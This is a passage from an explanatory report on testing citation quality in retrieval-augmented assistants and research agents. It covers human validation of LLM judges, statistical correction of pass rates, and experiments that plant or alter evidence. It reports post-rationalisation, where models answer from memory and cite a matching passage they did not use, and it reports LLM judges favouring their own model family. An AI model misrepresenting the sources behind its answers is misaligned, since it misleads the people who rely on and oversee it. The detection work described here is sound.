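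Support also fell as the agents searched more. When the limit on searches and other tool calls rose from 2 to 150, the share of supported citations dropped from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The links still worked and the pages were still on topic. Onweller and colleagues suggest that the models had too much material to keep track of. Part of the drop may also come from the scoring, which judged each citation alone. A claim that combines two pages, like the 30 days of leave, would fail when checked against either page alone, and reports that draw on more pages probably contain more such claims. Joining the cited pages before checking, as ALCE does, avoids this problem.

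Averages over several agents can also mislead. In the link audit by Rao and colleagues, research agents invented 10.7% of their links, while ordinary models with search invented 4.8%. But the audit covered only two research agents, and Google's supplied nearly three quarters of their links. Google's agent invented 13.3% of its links and OpenAI's invented 3.5%, a lower rate than six of the eight ordinary models. The comparison shows a problem with Google's agent more than with research agents in general.

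To repair such a system, its builders need to know where the errors begin. Many research agents are teams of models in which one summarises web pages, another turns the summaries into notes, and an orchestrator writes the report. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, compared each component's output only with the material it had received. Their method sorts errors into four types:

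- The component's input doesn't support the statement.
- The statement relies on input that had no citation.
- The input had a citation, but the component dropped it.
- The component kept some of the necessary citations and lost others.

An LLM judge made these decisions and agreed with human annotators on 76% of 50 sentences, so the detailed shares are approximate. In Nvidia's AI-Q, a leading open-source research agent, the orchestrator introduced 84.7% of the errors in the final reports. About 31% of the orchestrator's errors were statements that its input didn't support. In the rest, it passed on the information correctly but mishandled the citations.

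The component that wrote AI-Q's notes made mistakes in 71% of its sampled sentences, compared with 31% for the orchestrator, but many of its sentences never reached a report. Testing each component separately would therefore have led the builders to the wrong repair. Hirsch and colleagues instead told the orchestrator not to use uncited information and gave it the original web page snippets in place of the rewritten notes. Citation recall rose by 5 points, and the quality of the reports did not fall.

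## Checking automatic scorers against human judgement

Automatic scorers produced most of the figures in the last two sections, and the scorers' errors can be large. The September 2026 study of medical questions could correct for its classifier's strictness only because people had judged some of the same statements. An employer similarly needs people to judge some of its own assistant's answers, because a scorer's accuracy on published data does not reliably predict its accuracy elsewhere.

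### How scorers fail when the data change

Ding and colleagues tested eight scorers on three tasks that are often all called "attribution": finding the passage that a sentence came from, deciding whether cited evidence supports a sentence in a generated answer, and deciding whether evidence supports a short fact-checking claim. On the fact-checking claims, the three scorers trained to recognise support had AUROCs of 0.81 to 0.89, while the five that measure resemblance had AUROCs of 0.60 to 0.63. But an embedding comparison was better than an entailment model at finding a sentence's source among similarly worded passages, succeeding 93% of the time compared with 59%.

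Judging generated answers is the task most similar to a citation test. For this task, the team used 1,610 human labels from four datasets and 2,150 from a separate dataset, HAGRID. The table gives each scorer's AUROC, where 0.5 is equivalent to random guessing.

| Scorer | AttributedQA | LFQA | Stanford-GenSearch | ExpertQA | HAGRID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared words | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.54 | 0.75 |
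| Embeddings (MiniLM) | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.72 |
| Embeddings (MPNet) | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.75 |
| Blend of words and embeddings | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| BERTScore | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.57 | 0.79 |
| Entailment model (MNLI) | 0.90 | 0.53 | 0.82 | 0.57 | 0.80 |
| Entailment model (FEVER) | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| MiniCheck | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.79 |

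The two entailment models were trained on different data, shown in their labels. The MNLI model was the best scorer on AttributedQA, which has short claims, but barely better than guessing on LFQA, which has long answers. BERTScore, which matches each word's embedding to the closest one in the other text, did best on LFQA. No scorer was within the margin of error of the best one on all four main datasets.

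Long answers alone don't explain the MNLI model's failure on LFQA, because it had the best score on HAGRID, where answers are also long. HAGRID's evidence consists of short quotes, whereas LFQA's averages 321 words, so long evidence may be part of the cause. However, doubling the amount of text the model could process didn't help, and on evidence of similar length it still did much better on AttributedQA than on ExpertQA (0.93 against 0.60). The FEVER model and MiniCheck both did better on LFQA, so the failure is specific to the MNLI model. The audit therefore gives a reason not to rely on any single scorer, but it doesn't show that entailment models in general are unsuitable.

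A tester without labels for their own data might choose the scorer with the best average on other people's datasets. Ding and colleagues simulated this by hiding one of four datasets at a time. When AttributedQA was hidden, BERTScore had the best average on the other three, but it scored 0.21 below the best scorer on AttributedQA. When LFQA was hidden, the MNLI model had the best average, but it scored 0.38 below the best scorer on LFQA. MiniCheck had the best average in the other two cases, with gaps of 0.06 and 0.04. The average gap across the four datasets was 0.172.

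Using MiniCheck everywhere would have lost only 0.044, but that figure benefits from hindsight, because the team picked MiniCheck as the best fixed choice after seeing results on all four datasets. A second test on eight other datasets gives better grounds for starting with MiniCheck. Its average loss there was 0.015, though its worst was 0.099.

The audit measured how well scorers separate supported sentences from unsupported ones. It didn't test whether changing the scorer would change which of two complete systems ranks higher. A mediocre scorer could still rank systems correctly if it makes similar errors on all of them.

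### Validating a scorer on the tester's own answers

Suppose the employer wants to know what share of the handbook assistant's answers are fully supported, meaning the retrieved text supports every claim, and plans to have an LLM judge pass or fail each answer. The tester first draws 200 answers at random and checks that they cover all the question types and both short and long answers. If a question type is too rare, the tester can add more examples of it, but must then weight the results to match the real mix of questions.

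Two people label each answer independently. They see the question, the retrieved text and the answer, but not the judge's verdict. In this invented example of 200 answers, both people pass 160 and both fail 24, so they agree on 184, or 92%. Only the first person passes another 10, and only the second passes the remaining 6.

Some of that agreement is due to chance, since both people pass most answers. Cohen's kappa removes it. Write *p*ₒ for the observed agreement and *p*ₑ for the agreement expected if each person passed answers at random at their own rate, here 85% and 83%:

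$$p_e = 0.85 \times 0.83 + 0.15 \times 0.17 = 0.731 \qquad \kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.92 - 0.731}{1 - 0.731} \approx 0.70$$

Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance gives 0. A low kappa often means that the instructions are unclear, for example about whether an answer may add common knowledge. The tester should fix them and have the answers labelled again, because no scorer can match labels that people can't reproduce. Here the two people discuss their 16 disagreements and settle on 170 passes and 30 fails. The tester then compares the judge with these labels:

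| | People pass | People fail |
|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 166 | 16 |
| Judge fails | 4 | 14 |

The judge is right on 180 of the 200 answers, but a judge that passed every answer would be right on 170. It passes 166 of the 170 supported answers (a sensitivity of 0.98) but flags only 14 of the 30 unsupported ones (a specificity of 0.47). Its kappa with the agreed labels is 0.53. Because there are only 30 unsupported answers, the true specificity could be between about 0.30 and 0.64.

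A scorer that outputs a number also needs a cut-off, and the best choice depends on how serious each kind of error is. Suppose a checker with a cut-off of 0.5 flags 18 of the 30 unsupported answers and 9 of the 170 supported ones. With a cut-off of 0.8, it flags 26 unsupported answers and 34 supported ones. If both kinds of error are equally serious, 0.5 is better, with 21 errors against 38. If missing an unsupported answer is five times as serious as a false alarm, 0.8 is better, with a weighted total of 54 against 69. The tester should choose the cut-off on half the sample and report its accuracy on the other half, because accuracy is usually higher on the data used to choose the cut-off.

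The tester needs to compare the judge with human labels again whenever the judge model, its prompt or the way it splits answers into claims changes. The tester can reuse the same labels as long as the assistant's answers are still of the same kind. A new type of document or a different language requires new labels.

### Human and LLM judges at TREC

The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC) is an annual evaluation run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025) compared NIST's trained assessors with GPT-4o on answers from 45 systems to 36 questions. The assessors and GPT-4o graded whether the first passage cited for each sentence supported it fully, partly or not at all.

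On 22 of the questions, the assessors worked without seeing GPT-4o's grades, and their grades matched GPT-4o's 56% of the time. The published totals imply that chance alone would produce 34% agreement, so kappa is about 0.33. GPT-4o graded 18% of the 6,742 sentences as having no support, while the assessors graded 35% that way. With half credit for partial support, the average grade was 0.64 from GPT-4o and 0.53 from the assessors.

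On the other 14 questions, the assessors saw GPT-4o's grade before giving their own, and agreement rose to 72%. The different questions may explain part of the rise, but seeing GPT-4o's grades probably also influenced the assessors. A tester who asks people to correct a judge's grades will therefore tend to overestimate the judge's accuracy.

Although GPT-4o and the assessors disagreed about many sentences, they agreed much more closely on how to rank whole systems. Kendall's τ, the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order, was above 0.79, so they put roughly nine in ten pairs of systems in the same order.

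Some of the disagreements were the assessors' mistakes. Another person regraded 537 of them without relying on either grade. For the questions that assessors had graded from scratch, this person matched GPT-4o 51% of the time and the assessor 31%. Assessors sometimes missed support in the middle of a passage, or seem to have relied on what they already knew. GPT-4o sometimes overlooked the end of a sentence or confused related terms, such as police and security specialists. Thakur and colleagues conclude that LLM judges can be a reliable alternative to people. The recheck only weakly supports that conclusion, because it relied on one person and covered only disagreements. It better supports having two people label each answer.

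*Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with longer questions and a newer judge, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS 120B. The judge again ranked systems much as people did and again tended to score them higher, giving the top system 0.95 where people gave it 0.84. But people gave one system a support score of 0.48, which placed it 17th, while the judge gave it 0.79, which placed it 6th. An error like this could mislead an employer choosing between two systems, even if the judge ranks most systems well.

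The organisers also tested automatic grading of document relevance on a five-point scale. The best entry matched the human grade only 34% of the time, but a group of models ranked complete retrievers in nearly the same order as the human assessors did.

The newest benchmark, described in *Auto-Judge* (Farzi, Hagen and colleagues, 2026), tests automatic judges. It measures their agreement with human assessors on individual labels separately from their agreement on rankings. It collects the judges' output before the human labels are public, so the models can't have learned them. Entries to TREC Auto-Judge were due on October 14, 2026, and each had to score every system in a track.

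### Faults that an overall agreement rate can hide

A judge may give higher scores to text from its own model family. Farzi and colleagues list this self-preference as a known problem, along with circularity, where a system and its judge work so similarly that the judge can't detect the system's faults. One example is the citation scorer that gave inflated results when it was also used to select answers. A later section describes how the models that built RefusalBench also approved their own questions.

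To check whether a judge favours some systems, the tester should compare its pass rate with human raters' separately for each system. Suppose the judge's pass rate is 9 points above the human raters' for a system built on a model related to the judge, and 3 points above for a system built on an unrelated model. The related system then has an unfair advantage of 6 points, which an average over both systems would hide.

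Agreement between judges from different companies can't replace human labels, because models can share the same errors. Ding and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4 label 160 sentences. The models' kappa was 0.83 with each other but only about 0.47 with people. In the TREC recheck, Llama 3.1 405B also agreed with GPT-4o far more often than with the assessors.

The wording and layout of the prompt also matter, as GPT-4o's uneven results on labelled summaries suggested earlier. The TREC organisers noticed informally that GPT-4o judged better when it received one passage at a time. The tester therefore validates a particular model with a particular prompt.

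A provider may also update a model without changing its name, so the tester should record the exact version, save every verdict and regularly rerun the model on the labelled sample. An open-weight model stored locally avoids this problem, though its verdicts may still vary between runs.

An automatic scorer may fail to score some answers. When Ding and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.8 as a scorer, it stayed above chance, with AUROCs from 0.73 to 0.92 on the four main datasets, but it returned no usable score for 72 of 480 sentences. Giving those sentences a neutral 0.5 lowered the range to 0.71–0.89. If hard cases are more likely to go unscored, leaving them out makes a judge look better than it is, so testers should report the number of unscored cases.

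### Correcting a pass rate with a small human sample

Suppose the employer's judge passes 90% of 2,000 further answers. On the 200 checked answers, it passed 182 (91%) and people passed 170 (85%), so it was too generous by 6 points. Subtracting that difference gives a corrected pass rate of 84%:

$$\hat{\theta} = 0.90 - (0.91 - 0.85) = 0.84$$

This is the simplest case of the method in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023). It requires no assumptions about how the judge works, but the checked answers must be a random sample of the same kind of answers as the 2,000.

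The estimate needs an interval that includes the uncertainty in both sets of answers. Write *N* for the 2,000 answers, *n* for the 200 and *p* for the judge's pass rate on the 2,000. The quantity *s*² is the variance of the judge's error, which is 1 when the judge wrongly passes an answer, −1 when it wrongly fails one and 0 otherwise. With 16 errors of the first kind and 4 of the second, *s*² = 20/200 − 0.06² = 0.0964, and the 95% margin is

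$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N} + \frac{s^2}{n}} = 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.09}{2000} + \frac{0.0964}{200}} \approx 0.045$$

The employer should therefore report 84%, with a 95% interval from 79.5% to 88.5%. The uncorrected estimate of 90% would have had a margin of only 1.3 points, so its interval would have excluded 84%.

Having the judge score 20,000 answers would only reduce the margin from 4.5 points to 4.3, while doubling the human sample to 400 would reduce it to about 3.3 if the error rates stayed the same. The 200 human labels alone give 85% with a margin of 4.9 points, so this judge has added very little precision. If it had made only 12 errors, all of them wrong passes, the margin would have been 3.5. With 26 or more errors and the same 6-point difference, the margin would have been wider than without the judge. *PPI++* (2023) addresses this by adjusting how much weight the judge's verdicts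 get, and its estimates are essentially never less precise than those from the human labels alone. Testers can also plan the sample size with the formulas in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), which warns that treating predictions as human labels leads to samples that are too small.

If the labels come from an earlier test, the 6-point difference may no longer apply. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, instead recommend the formula used in the medical study, which relies on the judge's sensitivity and specificity:

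$$\frac{0.90 + 0.467 - 1}{0.976 + 0.467 - 1} \approx 0.83$$

The 95% interval for this estimate runs from 74% to 91%. It is nearly twice as wide as the other interval because the judge misses more than half of the unsupported answers. However, the estimate stays valid if the share of good answers changes, as long as the judge's two error rates stay the same.

A judge with the same two rates can rank two systems correctly but understate the difference between them. If the systems' true pass rates are 85% and 75%, this judge would pass about 91% and 87% of their answers, shrinking a 10-point difference to about 4. If the judge's error rates differ between the systems, it can also rank them in the wrong order. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) identifies such differences as the main risk in using one set of human labels to correct scores for several models, and adds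 that small labelled samples can make corrected estimates unstable. A tester comparing two systems should label a sample of answers from each.

Saad-Falcon, Potts and colleagues (2023) built prediction-powered inference into *ARES*, a tool for evaluating retrieval-augmented systems. ARES generates questions and answers from the tester's documents and uses them to train small judges of passage relevance, faithfulness and answer relevance. It then uses human labels to correct the judges' scores, and the team found that this takes at least 150 labels. In tests on existing systems, the confidence intervals averaged 7.4 points wide for passage relevance and 6.1 for answer relevance.

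To test faithfulness scoring, ARES used two datasets with 200 human labels each. It estimated that 47.8% of answers in the first dataset were faithful, when the true figure was 45.8%, and 83.5% in the second, when the true figure was 85.9%. Both estimates are close, but the 200 labels alone would have given margins of error of about 7 and 5 percentage points, so this is weak evidence that the automatic judges helped. On the first dataset, the judge was right about only 62.5% of individual answers, so it is not fit to decide which answers an employee should see, even though correction can make its average usable.

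The judges also failed when the material differed too much from what they were trained on. A judge trained on English questions ranked systems inaccurately in other languages (a τ of 0.33) and on code (0.28). An employer that translates its handbook would have to validate its scorer again in each language.

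## Testing whether the system used the sources it cites

Suppose the handbook assistant tells an employee that full-time staff get 25 days of annual leave and cites passage 41, which gives that figure. The model may have taken the number from the passage, or answered from memory and then attached a passage that fitted. The scorers described so far can't distinguish the two cases, because they only compare texts.

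Wallat and colleagues call the second case post-rationalisation. The resulting citations may or may not support the answer. In their example, a model that has memorised the capital of Germany cites a document about Berlin's nightlife because the word "Berlin" appears in it. A check of citation support would flag that citation, but it would pass one to a document that names Berlin as the capital, even if the model had answered from memory.

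### Three conditions and two tests

Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful only if it meets three conditions:

1. The cited passage was among those the system retrieved.
2. The passage supports the claim.
3. The passage influenced the claim.

A tester can check the first condition in the system's logs and the second with the methods for citation support. Checking the third, source use, requires an experiment. The paper derives two tests from this third condition.

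One way to test whether the system used a cited passage is to alter the relevant fact in it. The claim should change too. If the model instead relies on another passage or on memory, it should cite that passage or drop the citation.

The other test measures attribution consistency by adding something irrelevant. If the answer stays the same, its citations should too. Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, suggest measuring consistency as a distance between the sets of sources from two runs. The Jaccard distance, for example, is one minus the number of shared sources divided by the number of distinct sources across both runs. If the claim about taking 30 days next year cites passages 41 and 43 in one run and only 41 in the next, the distance is 1 − 1/2 = 0.5. Consistency matters when someone, such as a legal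 adviser, has to document the basis of a decision later.

A system can pass both tests and still misdescribe some of its sources. A model that always answers from memory and always picks the same matching passage would have perfect attribution consistency.

### Changing the evidence

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, ran the first test on six open models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Their software finds a number, often a year, that appears in both the answer and the retrieved passages. It replaces the number with a false one throughout the passages and asks the question again. In the handbook, a tester could change the allowance in passage 41 from 25 days to 27:

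| New reply | What it indicates |
|---|---|
| 27 days, citing passage 41 | The passage determined the figure |
| 25 days, citing passage 41 | The figure probably came from memory, and the citation is now wrong |
| 25 days, with no citation | The figure probably came from memory, but the reply doesn't credit a passage |
| 27 days, citing passage 41, with a note that 25 is more usual | The passage determined the figure, and the model flagged a conflict |

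The smallest model kept the old number in 1.2% of the cases that gave a clear result, compared with 13.3% for the largest model and 15.7% for Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters). In one case, the altered passages gave 1952 as the year of the film *Smokey and the Bandit*, but the model still wrote 1977 and cited three of those passages. In the four models with at least 3 billion parameters, 89–100% of the answers from memory had a citation, about the same as for answers from the passages, so the presence of a citation could not be used to tell where an answer came from.

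The results depend heavily on how the tester makes the change. At first the team edited the passages but not their titles, so the true year still appeared in headings such as "2016 Summer Olympics". Fixing this, and dropping cases where the question contained the number, cut the rate for one model from 18.7% to 8.2%. That model's rate was 4.6% when the false date was 2 to 5 years from the true one and 16.3% when it was 120 to 200 years away. A model may read a passage and reject an absurd date, and the test counts that as answering from memory. A tester should therefore choose a believable replacement, such as 27 days rather than 270.

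Deleting a passage is a weaker test than altering it, because if another passage or the model's memory supplies the same number, the answer stays the same even when the model had used the deleted passage. Abbas and colleagues also scored each claim by how far its probability fell when they removed a passage. These scores were poor at distinguishing claims drawn from memory from claims drawn from the sources, with AUROCs of 0.54 to 0.67.

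A closed-book run can't show whether a model used the sources it cites either. One model could produce the right number without any passages for 220 claims, but when given altered passages, it followed them on 191 of those claims. Post-rationalisation is possible when a model already knows a fact, but that knowledge doesn't show that it happened.

The paper also reports that entailment models did no better than chance at identifying the answers from memory. Its explanation is that a model answering from memory picks a citation that agrees with its answer. This fits ordinary use but not this experiment, in which the team had removed the true number from the passages. For one model, the cited passage contained the answer's number in none of the 35 answers from memory and in 96.5% of the cited answers from the passages. A simple search for the number would have separated the two groups almost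 perfectly, so the entailment models had failed to detect a changed figure. Testers who rely on entailment models should add a separate check that numbers match. With unaltered passages, however, that check can't detect post-rationalisation, because the passage and the model's memory give the same number.

### Adding words to another passage

Wallat and colleagues ran a version of the second test on Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained for retrieval-augmented generation. They gave it questions people had typed into a search engine, each with five Wikipedia passages. From each answer they took a short cited statement, typically two to four tokens such as "Emperor penguin", and added it to the end of a different passage. Then they asked the question again. Stray words at the end of a passage don't support an answer, so they took a citation to the altered passage as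 a sign that the model was matching words.

| Passage that received the words | Cases in which Command R+ cited it |
|---|---|
| A random passage | 12% |
| A relevant passage that the answer had not cited | 57% |
| A passage that the answer had cited for something else | 55% |

The original statement reappeared in only 63–70% of the new answers. The 12% is 116 of the 936 cases where it reappeared. Wallat and colleagues also acknowledge that they assumed, without testing, that the added words don't change how the model arrives at its answer.

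Research on a model's internal workings gives one reason stray words might attract citations. Van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, asked Llama 3.1 8B the same questions with a relevant document and with an irrelevant one. They copied internal values from one run into the other to find which ones changed the model's tendency to start a citation. The decision to cite relied heavily on whether the same name, such as "Uganda", appeared in both the question and the document. The model's internal state at the answer was not among the strongest influences. Amplifying the parts of the model involved in citing restored more than 90% of missing citations, with almost no effect on answer accuracy.

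These results suggest that citing may be partly separate from answering. They come from one small model that usually saw one document at a time, and van Dort and Heuss didn't trace how the model produced its answers.

### A repetition with a control

The Command R+ experiment had no control run, so it can't show how often the model would have cited the same passages without the added words. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and added that control:

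1. The model answers a question from five passages and ends every sentence with exactly one citation.
2. Software takes four consecutive words from one sentence, choosing the four with the most characters, and adds them to a passage that the sentence didn't cite.
3. The model answers again with the same prompt.
4. The software finds the sentence in the new answer that best matches the original and checks whether it cites the altered passage.
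5. The tester finds the citation rate for the same passages without the planted words and subtracts it.

$$\text{effect of planting} = P(\text{cites the passage} \mid \text{words planted}) - P(\text{cites the passage} \mid \text{words not planted})$$

In one case the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. The researchers then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited that summary instead, although the article about Ledger was still in the prompt.

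The main version of the test plants the words in a retrieved passage that the answer had not cited:

| Dataset | Cited with planted words | Cited without them | Effect of planting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 52 of 371 | 0 of 371 | 14.0% |
| QAMPARI | 29 of 319 | 0 of 319 | 9.1% |
| HAGRID | 64 of 433 | 0 of 433 | 14.8% |
| RAGTruth | 25 of 864 | 0 of 864 | 2.9% |

The control rate must be zero because removing the four words restores the original prompt. The model always chooses the most probable next token, so it repeats its original answer, which didn't cite that passage. RAGTruth uses web pages, while the other datasets use Wikipedia, and RAGTruth's answers are longer. The study's results don't show which difference explains the low rate. A rate from one collection of documents therefore doesn't reliably predict the rate on another.

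The test with random passages needed new control runs because the researchers had replaced one of the five passages as well as adding words. Without the planted words, the models cited the random passage in only 17 of 7,625 cases. After subtracting the control, the effect for Qwen on Natural Questions was 10.8%, close to the 12% for Command R+ on the same dataset.

The two studies differ far more on relevant passages that the answer had not cited, with 14.0% in Khan and Bhuyan's study and 57% in the Command R+ study. One likely reason is that Khan and Bhuyan allowed only one citation per sentence, so the altered passage had to replace the original one, whereas Command R+ could cite several passages for one statement and add the altered one to them. The studies also used different models and counted claims differently. Khan and Bhuyan included every claim, whether or not the planted words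 reappeared in the new answer. But even if they had excluded 40% of the claims, all of them unaffected by the planting, their figure would have risen only to about 23%.

### A control rate of 100%

The control matters most when the tester adds words to a passage that the answer already cited for something else. Suppose the handbook assistant cites passage 41 for the 25 days and passage 44 for booking through the portal. The tester adds "through the staff portal" to passage 41 and asks again. The assistant still needs to cite passage 41 for the 25 days, so if the tester counts any citation of that passage as a failure, the assistant will fail even if it does nothing wrong.

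This version of the test uses only passages that the original answer cited. Without the planted words, the model repeats that answer and its citations, so the control rate is 100%. On Natural Questions, the model cited the altered passage somewhere in its new answer in 58 of 69 cases, or 84%. Subtracting the control gives 84% − 100% = −16 percentage points, so the planted words, if anything, made the model less likely to cite the passage. Without the control, the 84% rate would look like a severe problem.

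A stricter count includes only citations attached to the claim that supplied the words. The control is then close to zero, and the effect of planting ranges from 10.6% to 19.7% across the four datasets. Only the RAGTruth figure, 10.6%, comes from a large enough sample to be reliable.

The 55% for Command R+ would be meaningless for the same reason if it counted any citation of the altered passage. Wallat and colleagues describe the stricter count, which would make most of the 55% a real effect, but they report no control run that could confirm this. The figure is therefore weak evidence that post-rationalisation is common. The result for relevant uncited passages is better evidence because the original answers had not cited those passages.

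### What the planting test measures

Khan and Bhuyan conclude that roughly one citation in seven on the Wikipedia-based questions is unfaithful. Their experiment supports only the narrower conclusion that four planted words can redirect about that share of citations. In the Heath Ledger case, the model may well have used the article about Ledger for its original answer, in which case its original citation was faithful. The test shows that attribution is inconsistent, but it doesn't show how many ordinary citations name a source the model didn't use.

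Some of the redirected citations may also have an innocent explanation. Once the researchers have planted the words, the altered passage contains part of the claim, and the model was instructed to answer only from the passages. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that citing the altered passage could count as following instructions, and they didn't check by hand how often this explanation applies.

Testing with wholly irrelevant passages avoids that ambiguity. Models rarely cite such a passage for the claim (17 citations in 7,625 control cases), but that count doesn't show whether the claim kept its original citation, so a tester has to record that separately.

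### Search agents trained on correct answers

A search agent runs several searches and reasons between them. Developers often train these agents with reinforcement learning that rewards a final answer for matching a reference. Khan and Bhuyan tested whether this training also improves source use, by comparing three agents with the Qwen model from which all three were built. The figures are the effect of planting words in a relevant uncited passage:

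| Dataset | Original model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

No agent was clearly better than the original model. R-Search was worse on all four datasets, but the difference was statistically clear only on RAGTruth. The result is plausible because none of the rewards depended on the citations.

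The study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 7 percentage points. That is half of the original model's rate on Natural Questions, so the study might well have missed a one-third reduction from training there. On RAGTruth, a 7-point improvement was impossible because the original rate was only 2.9%. But the intervals there are narrower, and the plausible change for Search-R1 ranges from an improvement of 0.5 points to a worsening of 3.0.

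Khan and Bhuyan gave every model the same passages and didn't let the agents search. This kept the evidence constant, but it meant the agents worked in an unfamiliar format, and Search-R1 declined to answer 52% of the QAMPARI questions, compared with 37% for the original model. An agent that chooses its own searches might cite differently.

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, examined agents during their own searches. They measured whether each search follows from the agent's written reasoning, whether the reasoning after a search follows from the retrieved text, and whether the final answer follows from the reasoning. The second measure is the most relevant to source use. For it, an LLM judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, marked reasoning as a failure if it ignored or contradicted the retrieved text or added unsupported claims.

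On HotpotQA, Search-R1 scored 0.564 on this measure, ReSearch scored 0.586, and DeSA scored only 0.160, although their accuracy was almost the same (43%, 41% and 42%, respectively). A version of Search-R1 with an extra reward for correct formatting scored 0.236, again with similar accuracy. This version often searched again without discussing what it had just retrieved. Accuracy therefore gave almost no indication of whether an agent's reasoning followed the evidence.

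These scores still check whether the retrieved text supports the system's written reasoning, rather than its answer. That reasoning can agree with the text without having produced the answer, so a high score doesn't show that the system used its sources.

Xu, Wu and colleagues then trained Search-R1 with an added reward, called VERITAS, for reasoning that follows the retrieved text. Over seven datasets, the average score for following the text rose from 0.608 to 0.697, and accuracy rose from 43.1% to 44.7%. The same small model supplied the reward and graded the result, so the gain in following the text may be inflated. Accuracy was measured by exact match with reference answers, so it doesn't have this problem.

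Khan and Bhuyan propose applying the training reward directly to citations, with a penalty whenever an agent's citation follows planted words. They haven't yet trained an agent this way.

### Running the tests on a commercial model

Most of the experiments above used small open models. *DS@GT ARC at LongEval* (2026) tested a newer commercial model, GPT-5.5, and reports that it was good at finding the relevant documents for scientific questions but scored only 0.417 on "citation faithfulness". The paper concludes that the model answered mostly from what it had learned in training. But the score only measures whether the cited documents support the answer, so it shows that many details were missing from those documents but not where the model got them.

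An employer can test whether a commercial model uses the sources it cites by editing the retrieved passages and reading the new answers, without access to the model's internals. Suppose the employer changes one number in the passage supporting each of 200 correctly cited handbook claims, and the assistant keeps the old number and the citation in 16 cases. The failure rate is 8%, with a 95% margin of error of about 4 points.

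To test attribution consistency, the tester replaces an uncited passage with an irrelevant one and checks whether each claim keeps its citation. Commercial models can give different answers to identical prompts, so claims may lose citations even when the passages stay the same. The tester should first measure this control rate by repeating the questions with nothing changed. If 10 of 200 claims lose their citation in that run and 22 do after the replacement, the irrelevant passage accounts for about 6 percentage points and ordinary variation for the other 5. The tester should report both figures, because an employee who asks the same question twice will encounter the ordinary variation too.

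### When support is enough

An employee who opens passage 41 and finds the 25-day allowance has good evidence for the claim, however the model arrived at it. Worledge and colleagues call this kind of citation corroborative and point out that it doesn't depend on the model, since the same passage would support the same claim from any other system. The handbook's rule applies to staff whether or not the model read it, so Abbas and colleagues go too far when they argue that a passage can't confirm a claim unless the model used it to produce that claim.

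So the objection is right that a reader who checks one claim in a clear, current document needs only a source that supports it. Readers who check can also notice when support is missing. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), people who checked random citations gave the answers an average trust rating of 7.55, compared with 7.73 for answers without citations, which was not a statistically significant difference. This doesn't show that checking affected trust, since people who were already suspicious may have been more likely to check.

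Source use matters more to the people who run the system, because documents change. As noted earlier, a model that relies on memory may keep giving last year's allowance, and it may also cite the new passage 41 for it. Changing the number in a test copy of the handbook can reveal this risk because it simulates the update before any employee depends on it. The risk can't be detected by testing citation support on this year's handbook.

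Whether the system used its sources also matters when documents disagree. The handbook requires two weeks' notice for leave, and the current managers' guide requires four. If a model takes the figure of two weeks from its training and then searches for a matching source, it will cite the handbook and may never mention the guide. The handbook fully supports the answer, so an employee who checks the citation will find nothing wrong.

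In law and medicine, the cited documents may be too complex for a reader to judge whether they support the answer. Wallat and colleagues argue that such readers need to know whether the model relied on the documents at all. Developers also need to know this to fix errors, since a supporting passage does little to explain why the model gave an answer. If a wrong answer came from an outdated passage, replacing the passage should correct it, but if it came from the model's memory, they have to change the prompt or the model.

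## Measuring whether the system refuses when it should

Faithfulness scores leave out refusals, as noted earlier. To measure them, a tester first labels each question as answerable or unanswerable from the retrieved text, either by hand or with an automatic rater for sufficient context. The system then answers or refuses, which gives four possible outcomes. Here are invented results for the handbook assistant on 100 questions:

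| | Answered | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| 70 answerable questions | 56 | 14 (false refusals) |
| 30 unanswerable questions | 6 (missed refusals) | 24 (correct refusals) |

The false refusal rate is 14/70 and the missed refusal rate is 6/30, so both are 20%. Many papers report precision and recall instead. Refusal precision is the share of refusals that were right, and refusal recall is the share of unanswerable questions that the system refused:

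$$\text{precision} = \frac{24}{24 + 14} \approx 0.63 \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{24}{30} = 0.80 \qquad F_1 \approx 0.71$$

The same calculation for answering gives a precision of 56/62, a recall of 56/70 and an F1 of about 0.85. This version counts any reply to an answerable question as a success, even a wrong one. Shin, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *ERA*, count only correct answers. Under their definition, F1 would fall to 0.80 if 3 of the 56 answers were wrong.

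*ERA* also counts a question as answerable if the model usually gets it right without documents, so the list of answerable questions differs between models. This definition would be wrong for the handbook assistant, which is not allowed to answer from memory.

### When unanswerable questions are rare

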